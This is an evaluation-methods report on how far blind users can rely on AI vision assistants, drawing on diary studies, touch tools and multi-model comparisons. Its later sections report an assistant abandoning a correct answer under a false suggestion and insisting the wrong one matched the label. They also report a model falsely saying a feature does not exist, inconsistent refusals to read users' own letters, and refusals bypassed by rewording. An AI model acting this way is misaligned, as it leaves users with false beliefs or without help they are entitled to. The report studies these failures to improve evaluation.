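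Users would miss a larger share of the errors but form only a third as many false beliefs. Even if they missed every error, the rate of false beliefs could not exceed 5%. Better accuracy therefore helps a great deal in this example, and an evaluator should not reject a system just because people catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

The 80% is an assumption, but some rise is plausible. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers searched pictures for a letter T among similar shapes, with help from simulated AI output that was 50% to 95% accurate. The workers were less likely to notice errors when accuracy was very high. They also had more trouble when the simulated AI failed to mark a T than when it marked the wrong shape, which suggests that omissions would be hard to catch even for people who can see the picture.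 *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) similarly found that people who label data missed a larger share of their targets when the targets were rare.

Higher accuracy can also fail to reduce total harm. If the rate of undetected errors falls to a third, but people ask three times as many questions because the system works so well, they will end up with as many undetected errors as before. Total harm also stays the same if people ask no more questions but each remaining error is three times as harmful on average, for example because the system now names soups correctly but still misreads doses. If a developer reports only that accuracy has reached 95%, the rate of undetected errors could be anywhere between 0% and 5%.

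Measuring the share of errors users notice becomes harder as systems improve. An evaluator who wants participants to hear 30 wrong answers needs about 125 answers at a 24% error rate and 600 at 5%. Planting extra errors shortens the test but may make people more alert than they would be at home. One way to check for this is to give one group of participants more errors than another and compare the share each group catches.

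The order of the answers matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the study was not about blind users, but a test that opens with an absurd error, such as reporting an accordion in the kitchen, could make people look unusually vigilant for the next answer or two. Evaluators can reduce this problem by randomizing the order for each participant.

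## Testing whether warnings and second opinions help

When users miss many of a system's errors, its developer may add a warning, a confidence rating or a second description from another model. An evaluator tests such an aid by running the detection test with and without it. The aid succeeds if users reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones.

Suppose a user hears 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, in three versions of the test:

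| Version | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Share of accepted labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10/86 ≈ 12% |
| General warning that AI makes mistakes | 14 of 20 | 11 of 80 | 6/75 = 8% |
| Barcode reader | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 6/82 ≈ 7% |

The warning lowers trust more than the barcode reader does. The user accepts 75 labels with the warning, compared with 82 with the barcode reader. But the barcode reader is the better aid, because the user catches as many errors with it and rejects fewer correct labels. In signal detection terms, the warning lowers c and leaves d′ at about 1.6, while the barcode reader raises d′ to about 2.2. The warning may still be worthwhile for medicine labels, where preventing four undetected errors easily outweighs seven needless rejections, but the developer shouldn't claim that it helps users tell correct labels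 from incorrect ones.

If an aid raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%, a test with about 90 wrong outputs in each version has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For the same chance of detecting a rise in needless rejections from 4% to 9%, the test needs about 380 right outputs in each version. Both samples need to be larger if a few people supply all the answers.

### Warnings that people explained away

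Morris's statement that blind people trusted captions that made little sense rests on *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017). In the first of the paper's two studies, six Twitter users who were blind or had minimal light perception went through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants beforehand that an algorithm had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that openings such as "I'm 98% sure" showed the algorithm's level of confidence.

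In one of the tweets, Hillary Clinton promised to disprove opponents who said that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption began "I am not really confident" and then described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A 56-year-old participant reconciled the tweet with the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She said she would probably have retweeted it as a photo of a skateboarder, and that her friends would then have complained about a political post. Yet she had rated her trust in the captions at only 50%, and said she never retweeted a picture until someone had looked at it for her.

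In another tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other, but the caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the tennis player might be gay. Another wanted to read the article to find out what a racquet had to do with it. He said he would understand if the object turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton racquet.

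The participants had noticed the warnings, and some joked about them. They knew that a caption could be wrong, but several underestimated how wrong. One lost confidence in the captions only after he heard accurate descriptions of some of the pictures. Developers could test whether playing new users a few real incorrect captions works better than telling them that errors happen.

### Positive and negative wording

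For the second study, 100 blind or visually impaired people filled in an online questionnaire about ten tweets. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four ways of wording the software's confidence. For a caption with 80% confidence, they were:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "I'm really confident…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong…" |
| Numbers | "There's an 80% chance…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong…" |

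Four of the captions fitted their tweets well and four fitted badly, like the skateboarder. Negative wording lowered trust in the captions that fitted badly but made no significant difference to trust in the others. It also changed how far people thought a caption helped them understand the picture:

| Average rating | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, captions that fitted badly (1–3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
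| Helpfulness, captions that fitted badly (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness, captions that fitted well (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Numbers and words did equally well. MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording because it made people more sceptical where scepticism was most needed.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlations between wording and ratings are small, about 0.12 to 0.17, and the ratings measure how much trust people reported, not how they acted. Based on the published figures, the analysis also appears to have treated about 400 ratings, four from each person, as if they came from 400 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If each person's ratings correlated at 0.3, the 400 ratings would carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The drop in trust would probably still be significant, but the gain in helpfulness for well-fitting captions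 would not.

The study also used a caption's fit with its tweet as a stand-in for correctness. All four badly fitting captions were at least partly wrong, but so were some that fitted well. A tweet asking for wildlife photos had the caption "a bear is swimming in the water" for a picture of two otters. A caption mentioning broccoli suited a tweet about summer food, but the plate held pasta with pesto. Negative wording made no clear difference to people's trust in the well-fitting captions, and it raised their average helpfulness. It may therefore have helped people reject absurd errors but not believable ones.

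Wording cannot correct a bad confidence value either. The software gave 98% confidence to a caption about a horse in a lush green field, when the picture showed an alligator crossing a golf course. People assigned negative wording without numbers heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this", which gave them no warning. The phrase for the next band down, "a small chance I could be wrong", covered confidence values from 61% to 85%, so the chance of error could be as high as 39%. Before trying the phrases on users, a developer should check that the system is calibrated and that each phrase suits the error rate behind it. The confidence values themselves had very little effect in this study, with average trust at 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones.

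### Whether the warning falls on the errors

A warning helps people tell right from wrong only if it comes up more often with wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people who reported no visual impairments. Most of them could not see what the AI had done, which put them in a position somewhat like a blind user's. They read recorded conversations in which a person had told GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, which of 24 similar puzzle pieces to place. The model had placed the right piece only about 36% of the time. Participants chose whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

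| Version | Wrong placements not accepted | Right placements not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 22% | 21% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 43% | 21% |
| Description, plus a warning on about half of the wrong placements | 64% | 26% |
| Description, plus a warning when the model was unsure | 50% | 40% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 70% | 35% |

The exact description met the criterion without any warning. It doubled the share of errors that people questioned and barely changed how they treated correct placements, because they could compare the described piece with the one they had asked for. A vision assistant could similarly mention features that a blind user can feel, such as a bottle's square shape and ridged cap, along with the name on the label.

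Adding a well-aimed warning worked better still, but the researchers needed the correct answers to place it, so no product could copy it. The fourth version, which is more realistic, used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to warn, and it flagged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Random warnings would have done almost as well, since nearly two-thirds of all placements were wrong. Compared with the description alone, people questioned 7 percentage points more of the wrong placements and 18 points more of the right ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this version was clearly worse than the well-aimed warning at helping people tell wrong placements from right ones.

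Putting warnings on some placements may also have made wrong placements without warnings more convincing. People accepted 56% of these when they saw only descriptions, and 62% when other placements carried warnings. This small difference may be chance, but evaluators should check for it, because users could take a missing warning as a sign that the answer is right. The errors without a warning may be the ones a blind user needs help with. When Poelitz and colleagues put look-alike pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, while the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. An app might similarly confuse Coca-Cola with Diet Coke and give no warning.

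*Believing without Seeing* (2025) shows people quality scores beside a model's explanation of its answer. It used questions from VizWiz but tested the scores with online workers, and it calls for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people. It also warns that users might rely too much on the scores. Blind users cannot check the scores either, so the scores need their own detection test.

### Exploring a picture by touch

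ImageExplorer, which Lee, Herskovitz and colleagues presented in 2022, gives users more information to compare with a caption. After someone uploads a picture, the app provides a caption, a list of detected objects and related tags. The user can then move a finger over the screen to find where things are. The University of Michigan, where the app originated, describes a second layer with the parts of each object, audio cues, and feedback on progress so that users don't miss anything. According to Choudhury, the app uses scene graphs, which record the objects in a picture and how they relate.

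If a caption describes a man on a horse but the user's finger finds a man above two wheels and a handlebar, the caption is probably wrong. In the University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*, developer Anhong Guo says he and his colleagues combined several AI tools to let people explore images in more detail.

Kim and colleagues' paper on 3D modelling reports that exploring images by touch made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors. The criterion also requires evaluators to measure how often people doubt a correct caption because the software missed an object or put it in the wrong place. The touch layers are also generated by AI, so if the object detector and the caption writer both mistake a dog for a cat, the user will find a cat where the caption says it is.

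Exploration also takes effort, which limits how often people will use it as a check. *ImageAssist* (Nair, Zhu and Smith, 2023) presents three tools meant to remove bottlenecks in touch exploration, including a menu of the areas in a picture with a beacon that directs the user to them. People may enjoy taking the time to explore a photograph of a friend's wedding, but they may not want to do so just to find out whether the milk has expired.

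### Comparing descriptions from several models

Many blind people already check an answer by running the picture through a second app. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their prototype gets three descriptions of a picture from each of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro then merges the nine descriptions. The user gets a combined description that includes the alternatives, such as "marble or glass or wood" for a tabletop. The user also gets a summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one of them mentioned.

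Fifteen people tested it, nine of them totally blind and six with light perception. They heard descriptions of nine pictures that the researchers had chosen because they were hard or ambiguous, including a blurred medicine bottle, a washing machine panel and an outfit. For each picture, participants had four minutes to point out anything unreliable. Everyone heard a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine for another three, and the merged version for the rest. The researchers then checked the reported claims against the pictures:

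| Version | Flags that were justified | Flags on correct claims | Share justified | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single description | 18 | 5 | 78% | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 69 | 17 | 80% | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 91 | 13 | 88% | 3.93 |

The first two columns leave out opinions and irrelevant comments. A justified flag could mark either a false claim or speculation that nobody could confirm from the picture.

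People flagged five times as many unreliable claims with the merged version as with a single description, and a larger share of their flags were justified. A general rise in suspicion would more likely have lowered that share. But nine descriptions contain many more claims than one, and therefore more errors to find, and the results don't show what share of the errors people caught. False alarms also rose, from 5 to 13. Without knowing how many correct claims people heard, we can't tell whether they became more likely to doubt a correct one. Perceived reliability fell, but the criterion does not count lower trust as a success.

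In a fairer test, the evaluator would choose claims in advance, such as the strength on the medicine bottle, and have everyone judge the same claims with and without the other descriptions. The evaluator could then calculate both shares. Including easy pictures would also help, since people may needlessly reject good descriptions of them.

When participants had a single description, 13 of their 24 flags were about missing detail, which is a poor clue to whether the rest is true. One person thought a chart description was very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the most inaccurate in the study. When participants had several descriptions, about 95% of flags were about inconsistencies. Relying on inconsistencies sometimes misled people. One participant doubted a correct figure for Romania on a crowded map because only some of the models' descriptions included it,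 but the others had just covered different countries. A tool should therefore separate contradictions from details that appear in only one model's description.

Eleven of the 15 participants preferred the summary to the other formats, and most found the full list too much to remember. They were divided over how to show support for each claim. Five preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "poorly supported", and four preferred no indicator. Percentages need particular care. If five of nine descriptions call the table top marble, the prototype can report 56%, but that doesn't mean there is a 56% chance that it is marble.

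Users can settle some disagreements with their other senses. When the models differed over whether a medicine bottle was square or rounded, one participant said he could tell by holding it, and would then be biased against the model that got it wrong. This is a reasonable way to choose between two descriptions, but a model that gets the shape right can still misread the dose.

### When agreement is evidence

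Suppose two apps read the same labels and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When both are wrong, they may still give different answers. If they give the same wrong answer in a fifth of those cases:

- agreements on a right answer = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- agreements on a wrong answer = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%
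- share of agreements that are wrong = 0.2 / 81.2 ≈ 0.25%

Agreement between these two apps is strong evidence. If the apps make identical errors, however, they always agree and are wrong in 10% of agreements, so the second app adds nothing. The table also shows what happens if a user rejects the first app's answer whenever the second one disagrees:

| How the errors are related | Agreements that are wrong | First app's errors caught | First app's right answers rejected |
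|---|---|---|---|
| Independent; same wrong answer in 20% of joint errors | 0.25% | 98% | 10% |
| Independent; same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors | 0.7% | 94% | 10% |
| Half of each app's errors are on the same labels; same wrong answer in 60% of those | 3.4% | 70% | 6% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even the ideal second opinion casts doubt on a tenth of the right answers, because the second app also makes mistakes. A disagreement shows only that at least one app is wrong. The criterion can be met in full only if the user has some way to settle the disagreement, such as scanning a barcode.

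Real models fall somewhere between the first row and the last. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. The questions were text with four options, so the 60% does not apply directly to photographs. Two models that misread a label could give many different wrong answers, but if a blurred 8 looks like a 3, both may read it as a 3.

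Two apps can also run on the same model. GPT-4o powered Be My AI at the time of the 2025 study, so someone who compared its answer with one from ChatGPT could have been asking the same model twice. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues quote a participant who would ask about a colour "a couple of times to make sure", but repeating a question can reveal a mistake only if the answers vary at random.

Agreement is least reliable when a scene is unusual. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which video models give a stable, unanimous and wrong answer because the footage contradicts common expectations. A blind cook who has put salt in a sugar jar might get the same wrong answer from every app. Disagreement does not always mean that a model has made a mistake, because some pictures are ambiguous. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*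 (2026), a paper on finding hallucinated passages in answers about images, found that disagreement among different models tracked disagreement among the people who marked those passages.

A developer who offers a second opinion should measure directly how often the two systems are wrong when they agree. To do this, the developer runs both systems on photographs taken by blind people and has sighted graders check the answers on which the systems agree. The developer should repeat the test whenever either system's model changes, because an update can make the two systems more alike. Agreement will usually be stronger evidence if the second answer comes from a new photograph as well as a different model, and stronger still if it comes from a barcode, since glare on the printed dose doesn't affect the bars.

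### Asking a person

A sighted person's errors are less likely to match the AI's. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants preferred sighted confirmation, or a comparison of several AI tools, for medication labels, test dates and medical reports. But each check takes extra effort. The woman who had her daughter look at pictures before retweeting them imitated the daughter's weary "mooooommmmm", and had learned to ask for as few words as possible. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) point out in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* that every outside check requires another person, device or trip, and that the original answer is gone by then.

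A second app can reduce the number of times a user has to ask. Imagine 1,000 labels, and a helper who always reads them correctly but takes four minutes each time:

| What the helper checks | Helper's time | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 67 hours | 0 |
| Disagreements between two independent apps | 12.5 hours | 2 |
| Disagreements between two apps that share half their errors | 8 hours | 30 |

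The apps in the last two rows match the first and third rows of the previous table. The pair with shared errors seems more convenient because it sends fewer questions to the helper, but it leaves 15 times as many errors. Having the helper read every medicine label would be safer.

Human checkers make mistakes too, and an evaluator should test them by the same criterion. In the puzzle experiment, people who could see the board accepted 30% of the wrong placements and questioned 35% of the right ones. How a user asks may also matter. A helper asked "Is this the 200 mg bottle?" may glance at it and say yes, but one asked "What strength is on the label?" has to read the number. An evaluator could compare the two questions on a human service such as Be My Eyes or Aira, using bottles whose strength is already known. The test should also record how long users wait and how many calls go unanswered.

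Some tools avoid these drawbacks by building the check into the product. Liu and colleagues' TouchingSpace puts a map on a laptop trackpad, which vibrates when the user's finger reaches a place, and lets the user ask an AI model about it. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried it, and some checked spoken directions by moving a finger to the place in question. Users can do this alone in seconds. Before the study, the model, a 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 83% of 393 test questions correctly, and at least 95% of those about direction and distance from the finger. It was most accurate on the questions that users could check most easily by touch. The map and the answers draw on the same geographic data, so touch can expose a mistake by the model but not a building that is missing from the map.

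## Measuring performance in daily use

People using a vision system at home choose what to photograph, what to ask and when to give up, and these choices affect how often the system fails them. Controlled tests miss this because participants judge answers that a researcher has prepared. Researchers can study daily use with a diary. Participants use an app for a week or more, and after each use they record what they wanted to know, where they were, how satisfied they were with the answer and how much they trusted it. The app saves the photograph and the whole conversation. Researchers then grade each answer against its photograph, so an entry can include both the user's rating and a grade for accuracy.

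Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran their GPT-4o study from October to December 2024. Of the 20 participants, 13 identified as blind and seven as having low vision, and each took part for two weeks. Commercial apps don't give researchers access to usage data, so the team built its own app, VisionPal, with a similar layout. GPT-4o described each photograph in only one sentence to encourage questions, and the participant could then ask for more. The app sent a daily reminder.

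The participants made 551 entries and asked 626 questions. One checked on her guide dog from a treadmill, another looked for a dropped AirPod, and a potter wanted to know how his clay sculptures would look to a sighted person. About two-thirds of the entries came from homes.

### Good descriptions, weaker answers

The first descriptions contained no hallucination in 91.8% of entries. Answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable. The researchers set aside 77 questions that the photographs could not answer and graded the other 549:

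| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| App declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| App ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

The one-sentence limit probably explains part of the gap. A short description contains few claims, and they can all be easy ones, such as "a box of pasta", but answering a question about the cooking time requires reading one particular number. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suspect that training on human feedback rewards answers that seem helpful over accurate ones, though they did not test this.

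Questions about text were the most common, and their answers had the most errors. Of 156 such questions, 54 (34.6%) got an answer with false content, such as a wrong oven temperature or portion size.

### Choosing the base for an error rate

The app gave false content in response to 22.2% of the answerable questions. This figure counts refusals and technical failures in the total, although a user who gets no answer cannot be misled by one. Leaving them out raises the error rate:

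| Base | Questions | Answers with false content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answerable questions | 549 | 122 | 22.2% |
| Questions the app answered | 468 | 122 | 26.1% |
| All answerable text questions | 156 | 54 | 34.6% |
| Text questions the app answered | 118 | 54 | 45.8% |

Someone who has just heard the app read a label needs to know the last figure, because almost half of such answers contained something false. To decide whether the app is worth opening, a person needs to know the share of all questions that it answered correctly. A developer could halve the 22.2% by making the app refuse half of all questions at random, but about 26% of the answers it still gave would be false.

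The 77 unanswerable questions are missing from every row, and the paper does not report how many of them the app declined. The app gave false content in response to 19.5% of all 626 questions if it declined all 77, or 31.8% if it made up answers to all 77.

The margin of error for the 22.2% would be about 3.5 percentage points if every question were independent. But three people asked more than a quarter of the questions, and each person's photographs tend to be similar, as do their interests. If results for the same person correlate at only 0.05, the margin grows to nearly 6 points. An evaluator can also calculate the error rate for each participant and average those rates, so that the most active users do not dominate the result.

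### What satisfaction and trust ratings measure

Participants rated 446 of the entries. Satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5 and trust averaged 3.76. Only 31 entries scored 1 or 2 for satisfaction, and only 26 did for trust. These counts can't be compared directly with the 122 answers that had false content, because one entry can contain several answers and some entries had no ratings. Even so, anyone who saw only the ratings would probably have guessed that errors were much rarer.

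Low scores mostly followed errors that people had discovered. The person who received the wrong aeroplane seat number found out while boarding and gave a satisfaction score of 1. The man who asked about mould on his cheese had a friend beside him who could see it. If he had been alone, he might have eaten the cheese and given the same answer a high score.

The following invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Two apps each give 100 answers, and users give 1 to an answer they know is wrong and 5 to every other answer:

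| App | Wrong answers | Errors users notice | Errors they don't notice | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.80 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 4.92 |

App B makes twice as many errors and leaves users with more than three times as many false beliefs, but it gets the higher rating because its errors are harder to notice. A developer who chose by rating would pick the more dangerous app.

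Ratings also reflect how much effort users spend getting information, which is a fair thing to complain about but unrelated to whether the information is true. One participant wrote of an exchange that "it just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!"

An inaccurate answer can also be useful. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, a woman photographed a church pew and the application described a "white device" on a wood cabinet. Because she knew where she was, she could work out that the "device" was a sheet of sermon notes. She rated the description 4 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3 out of 4 for trust.

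*Everyday Uncertainty*, by Tang and colleagues, reports interviews with 20 blind screen reader users between April and September 2024. The title refers to the participants' habit of scepticism towards AI, human helpers and information itself. Participants usually wanted a "good enough" answer, and what counted as good enough depended on the purpose. One man used AI to choose photographs to share online and did not care if it mistook a palm for another tree, as long as he could tell scenery from people. The kind of tree might matter for another task, so a diary should record what the person wanted.

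A rating given straight after an answer may also come too early. A blind member of Tang and colleagues' team used ChatGPT to learn the parts of a roof before speaking to a repair person, and he refined what he had learned when they spoke several days later. Evaluators can ask participants to rate some entries again at the final interview, once they have had time to act on the answers.

Ratings are still worth collecting because accuracy grades do not show whether an answer was relevant or took too much work to get. *Beyond Alternative Text* recommends considering helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking separately.

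### Inconsistent refusals

About one entry in six contained sensitive material such as medical or financial information, faces or names. The app was as inconsistent about describing people as it was about reading private letters. It repeatedly declined to tell one woman about gender or eye color, but it described two other people's own appearance to them without difficulty. One participant accidentally got past a refusal when he misspelled his request as "Discord a man there".

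Of the 59 refusals, 28 were for requests about text and another 15 were for requests to identify people or objects. When a system refuses to read a private letter, a blind person may have to either show it to somebody else or go without knowing what it says. An accuracy score that leaves out refusals would hide this problem.

Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees reported that Be My AI refused to describe a bathroom until he explained that he was worried about bumps on the floor. A diary can record whether the user tried again, what they changed, and whether they got an answer. An evaluator can also send the same request several times with small changes in wording to check whether refusals follow a consistent rule.

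### Comparison with an older captioning model

The earlier diary study predates conversational assistants such as Be My AI. Sixteen people, 12 blind and four with low vision, used an app with a Microsoft captioning model for two weeks. They could not ask follow-up questions, and the app could detect text but not read it.

| Measure | Microsoft captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Entries analysed | 316 | 551 |
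| Average satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Descriptions with the top accuracy score | 32% | 91.8% |

Satisfaction rose substantially, and it is the fairest comparison because both studies measured it on the same five-point scale. Trust also rose, although both the scale and the wording of the options had changed. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert the newer trust score to 3.07 on a four-point scale.

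The two accuracy figures measure different things. The older study graded how well a description matched what a sighted person would see, so leaving out the main object could lower the score. The newer study counted hallucinations, so omissions did not affect the score. Descriptions almost certainly improved, but the difference between 32% and 91.8% overstates the improvement. To measure it properly, researchers could run both models on the same photographs and grade every description by both standards.

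In the older study, more accurate descriptions received significantly higher ratings for satisfaction and trust, but that doesn't make ratings a substitute for accuracy. Many of the older model's errors may have been easy to notice, and people often already knew what they were photographing. In 38 entries, they were deliberately testing the app on familiar things. Satisfaction was highest in these entries, so a study with many of them may make an app look more satisfying than it would be in ordinary use.

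The older study also shows how omissions can affect decisions. One woman wanted to enter a chapel only if it was empty. The description mentioned no people, so she concluded that nobody was there. The photograph did show an empty chapel, but a model that had overlooked someone in a pew could have produced the same description.

### What diary studies leave out

All 20 participants in the GPT-4o study had used similar apps before, and beginners may take worse photographs or believe more of what they hear. The warning against relying on the app alone for critical decisions was sensible, but it may have led participants to ask fewer dangerous questions or check more answers. Participants also knew researchers would read their entries, which could have discouraged private questions. Some were travelling over the holidays, so the mix of tasks may not be typical of the rest of the year.

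Diaries also leave out the things people decide not to try. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report a three-week diary study of eight blind people who used GPT-5 to operate desktop programs. The software worked from screenshots and a list of on-screen controls, so the results concern computer screens, not photographs of the world. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. Others stopped attempting a kind of task after it had failed several times, which can raise the success rate even if the software hasn't improved. A weekly question about what people considered trying but didn't would recover some of this information.

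GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands. In another 34%, it finished at least one necessary step but not the whole task. When one participant wanted custom margins in Word, the software wrongly reported that Word had no such option, an error that could lead a user to stop looking for it.

Kodandaram and colleagues later gave the same commands to four other models, restarting each program every time. Claude Sonnet came closest to GPT-5, with 48.5%, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Four people graded the outcomes independently before settling their disagreements, and their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

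Replaying old requests is useful because diary studies take a long time to publish. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues finished collecting data in December 2024 and published in April 2026, by which time newer models were available. With participants' permission, an evaluator can give the saved photographs and first questions to a current model within days. Later questions are harder to replay, since a better first answer might have led the person to ask something else or nothing at all. The replay also cannot show whether users would have noticed the new model's mistakes, so the evaluator needs new participants to study that.

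### Live video

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes how six blind people and two with low vision used a version of ChatGPT that answers spoken questions about a live camera view, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Participants tried nine everyday tasks, such as comparing chocolate bars and finding a lift, with two researchers beside them. The tasks were realistic, but the study does not cover daily use or report success rates.

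ChatGPT did well when the answer was in plain view. It picked out the chocolate bar with 70% cocoa from three bars, and it helped a blind man tilt a label to reduce the glare. It did badly when people moved. One man slowly turned a spice bottle after ChatGPT agreed to tell him when the main label came into view, but it stayed silent throughout. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it. Even if all eighteen replies were correct, a 100% accuracy score would not show how tedious the search was.

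Some answers came from general knowledge instead of the camera. When a woman asked for the ingredients printed on two seasoning bottles, ChatGPT listed what such products usually contain and then asked whether she could read the label. Liu and colleagues found a similar failure in their video benchmark. Some models, when asked how long a washing machine had left, replied that the time was "visible" on the machine. A grader should mark such a reply as a failure even if it is true, because it doesn't tell the user how much time is left.

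ChatGPT also accepted false suggestions. It correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether they were peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and insisted that the new answer matched the label. Asking "are you sure?" can therefore lead the system to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Evaluators can test for this by questioning a sample of correct answers and counting how many the system changes.

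The video mode briefly displayed a warning not to rely on it for live navigation or safety decisions, but screen readers could not read the warning. Participants also relied on their own skills. A woman with some sight in one eye found a building's entrance by walking towards a bright area that ChatGPT had pointed out and listening for people at the door. An evaluator who recorded only that she reached the entrance would credit the software for her hearing and experience.

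Speed can conflict with accuracy in live use. Eight legally blind people who tested the system in *Audo-Sight* (2026) said they preferred a fast answer that corrects itself to a slower one that is more accurate at first. A fast answer that needs correcting may be fine for finding a chair but dangerous at a kerb, where someone may step into the road before the correction arrives. A test of such a system should record whether people act on the first answer.

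### Outcomes to record

An evaluator can learn more from a diary by recording what happened after each answer. The table uses the example of a woman who wants to know whether a carton of milk has expired:

| Outcome | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Whether she got what she needed, in her view and in the graders' | She drank the milk; graders confirmed the date |
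| Time taken | Minutes until she could act, with the number of photographs and questions | Four minutes, three photographs, two questions |
| Checks made | What she used to check and whether it changed her mind | Smelled the milk; it did not |
| Help sought | Whom she asked, how long she waited and whether they answered | Nobody |
| Harm or near miss | What went wrong or almost did, and how she found out | None known |

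Like a rating, a user's own report that she completed a task can be wrong, because she may have heard the wrong date without knowing it. Graders therefore need to check completion too, and they need a precise definition of it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which four blind people filled in paper forms with an assistant's help. They began writing in the right field in 63.2% of cases, but only 43.6% of their responses stayed entirely inside it, and either figure could be reported as the success rate. The survey also covers LifeInsight, a wearable assistant that 13 blind and low-vision people tried in six set scenarios each. They succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts (81%), but staged scenarios may be easier than the tasks people bring from their own lives.

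**Time taken.** Evaluators need to compare the time an app takes with the time users' alternatives would take. Four minutes to read a date is slow if a neighbour could have read it in ten seconds, but fast if the user would otherwise have waited until evening. In the *InSight* (2026) field study, 21 visually impaired people tried two versions of a navigation app and Apple Maps on three matched routes, each about 300 metres long with five turns and two signalled crossings. Only three of the 21 were blind, so their times would need separate reporting. The measured time should also include setup. Tang and colleagues point out in *Cripping AI* that personalised systems often require disabled people to do extra work collecting data and tuning them.

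One participant in the GPT-4o study gradually stopped checking the app's answers as they kept proving accurate. This saves time, but she may miss a later error. Recording which answers people check each week would show whether they keep checking the ones that matter most, such as doses.

Dey and colleagues found that AI tools are starting to replace asking family members for help with tasks such as reading a label. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees called volunteers far less often after he began using Be My AI. This may give people more independence and privacy, but it also removes someone who might have spotted a mistake. Evaluators should therefore check how accurate the AI's answers are when people no longer ask others for help.

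**Harm or near miss.** The man who almost microwaved macaroni cheese as a hot pie could report his near miss because he caught the error in time. Participants can't report errors they don't notice, so graders should also list the dangerous errors they find and ask what the person did next. Waiting until the final interview may be too late to prevent harm, so someone should check entries about medicine, allergies and food safety every day and contact the participant at once if an answer was dangerous.

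A few hundred entries are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none of 551 uses caused a serious injury, the true rate could still be about 1 in 180, or about two injuries a year for someone who uses the app once a day.
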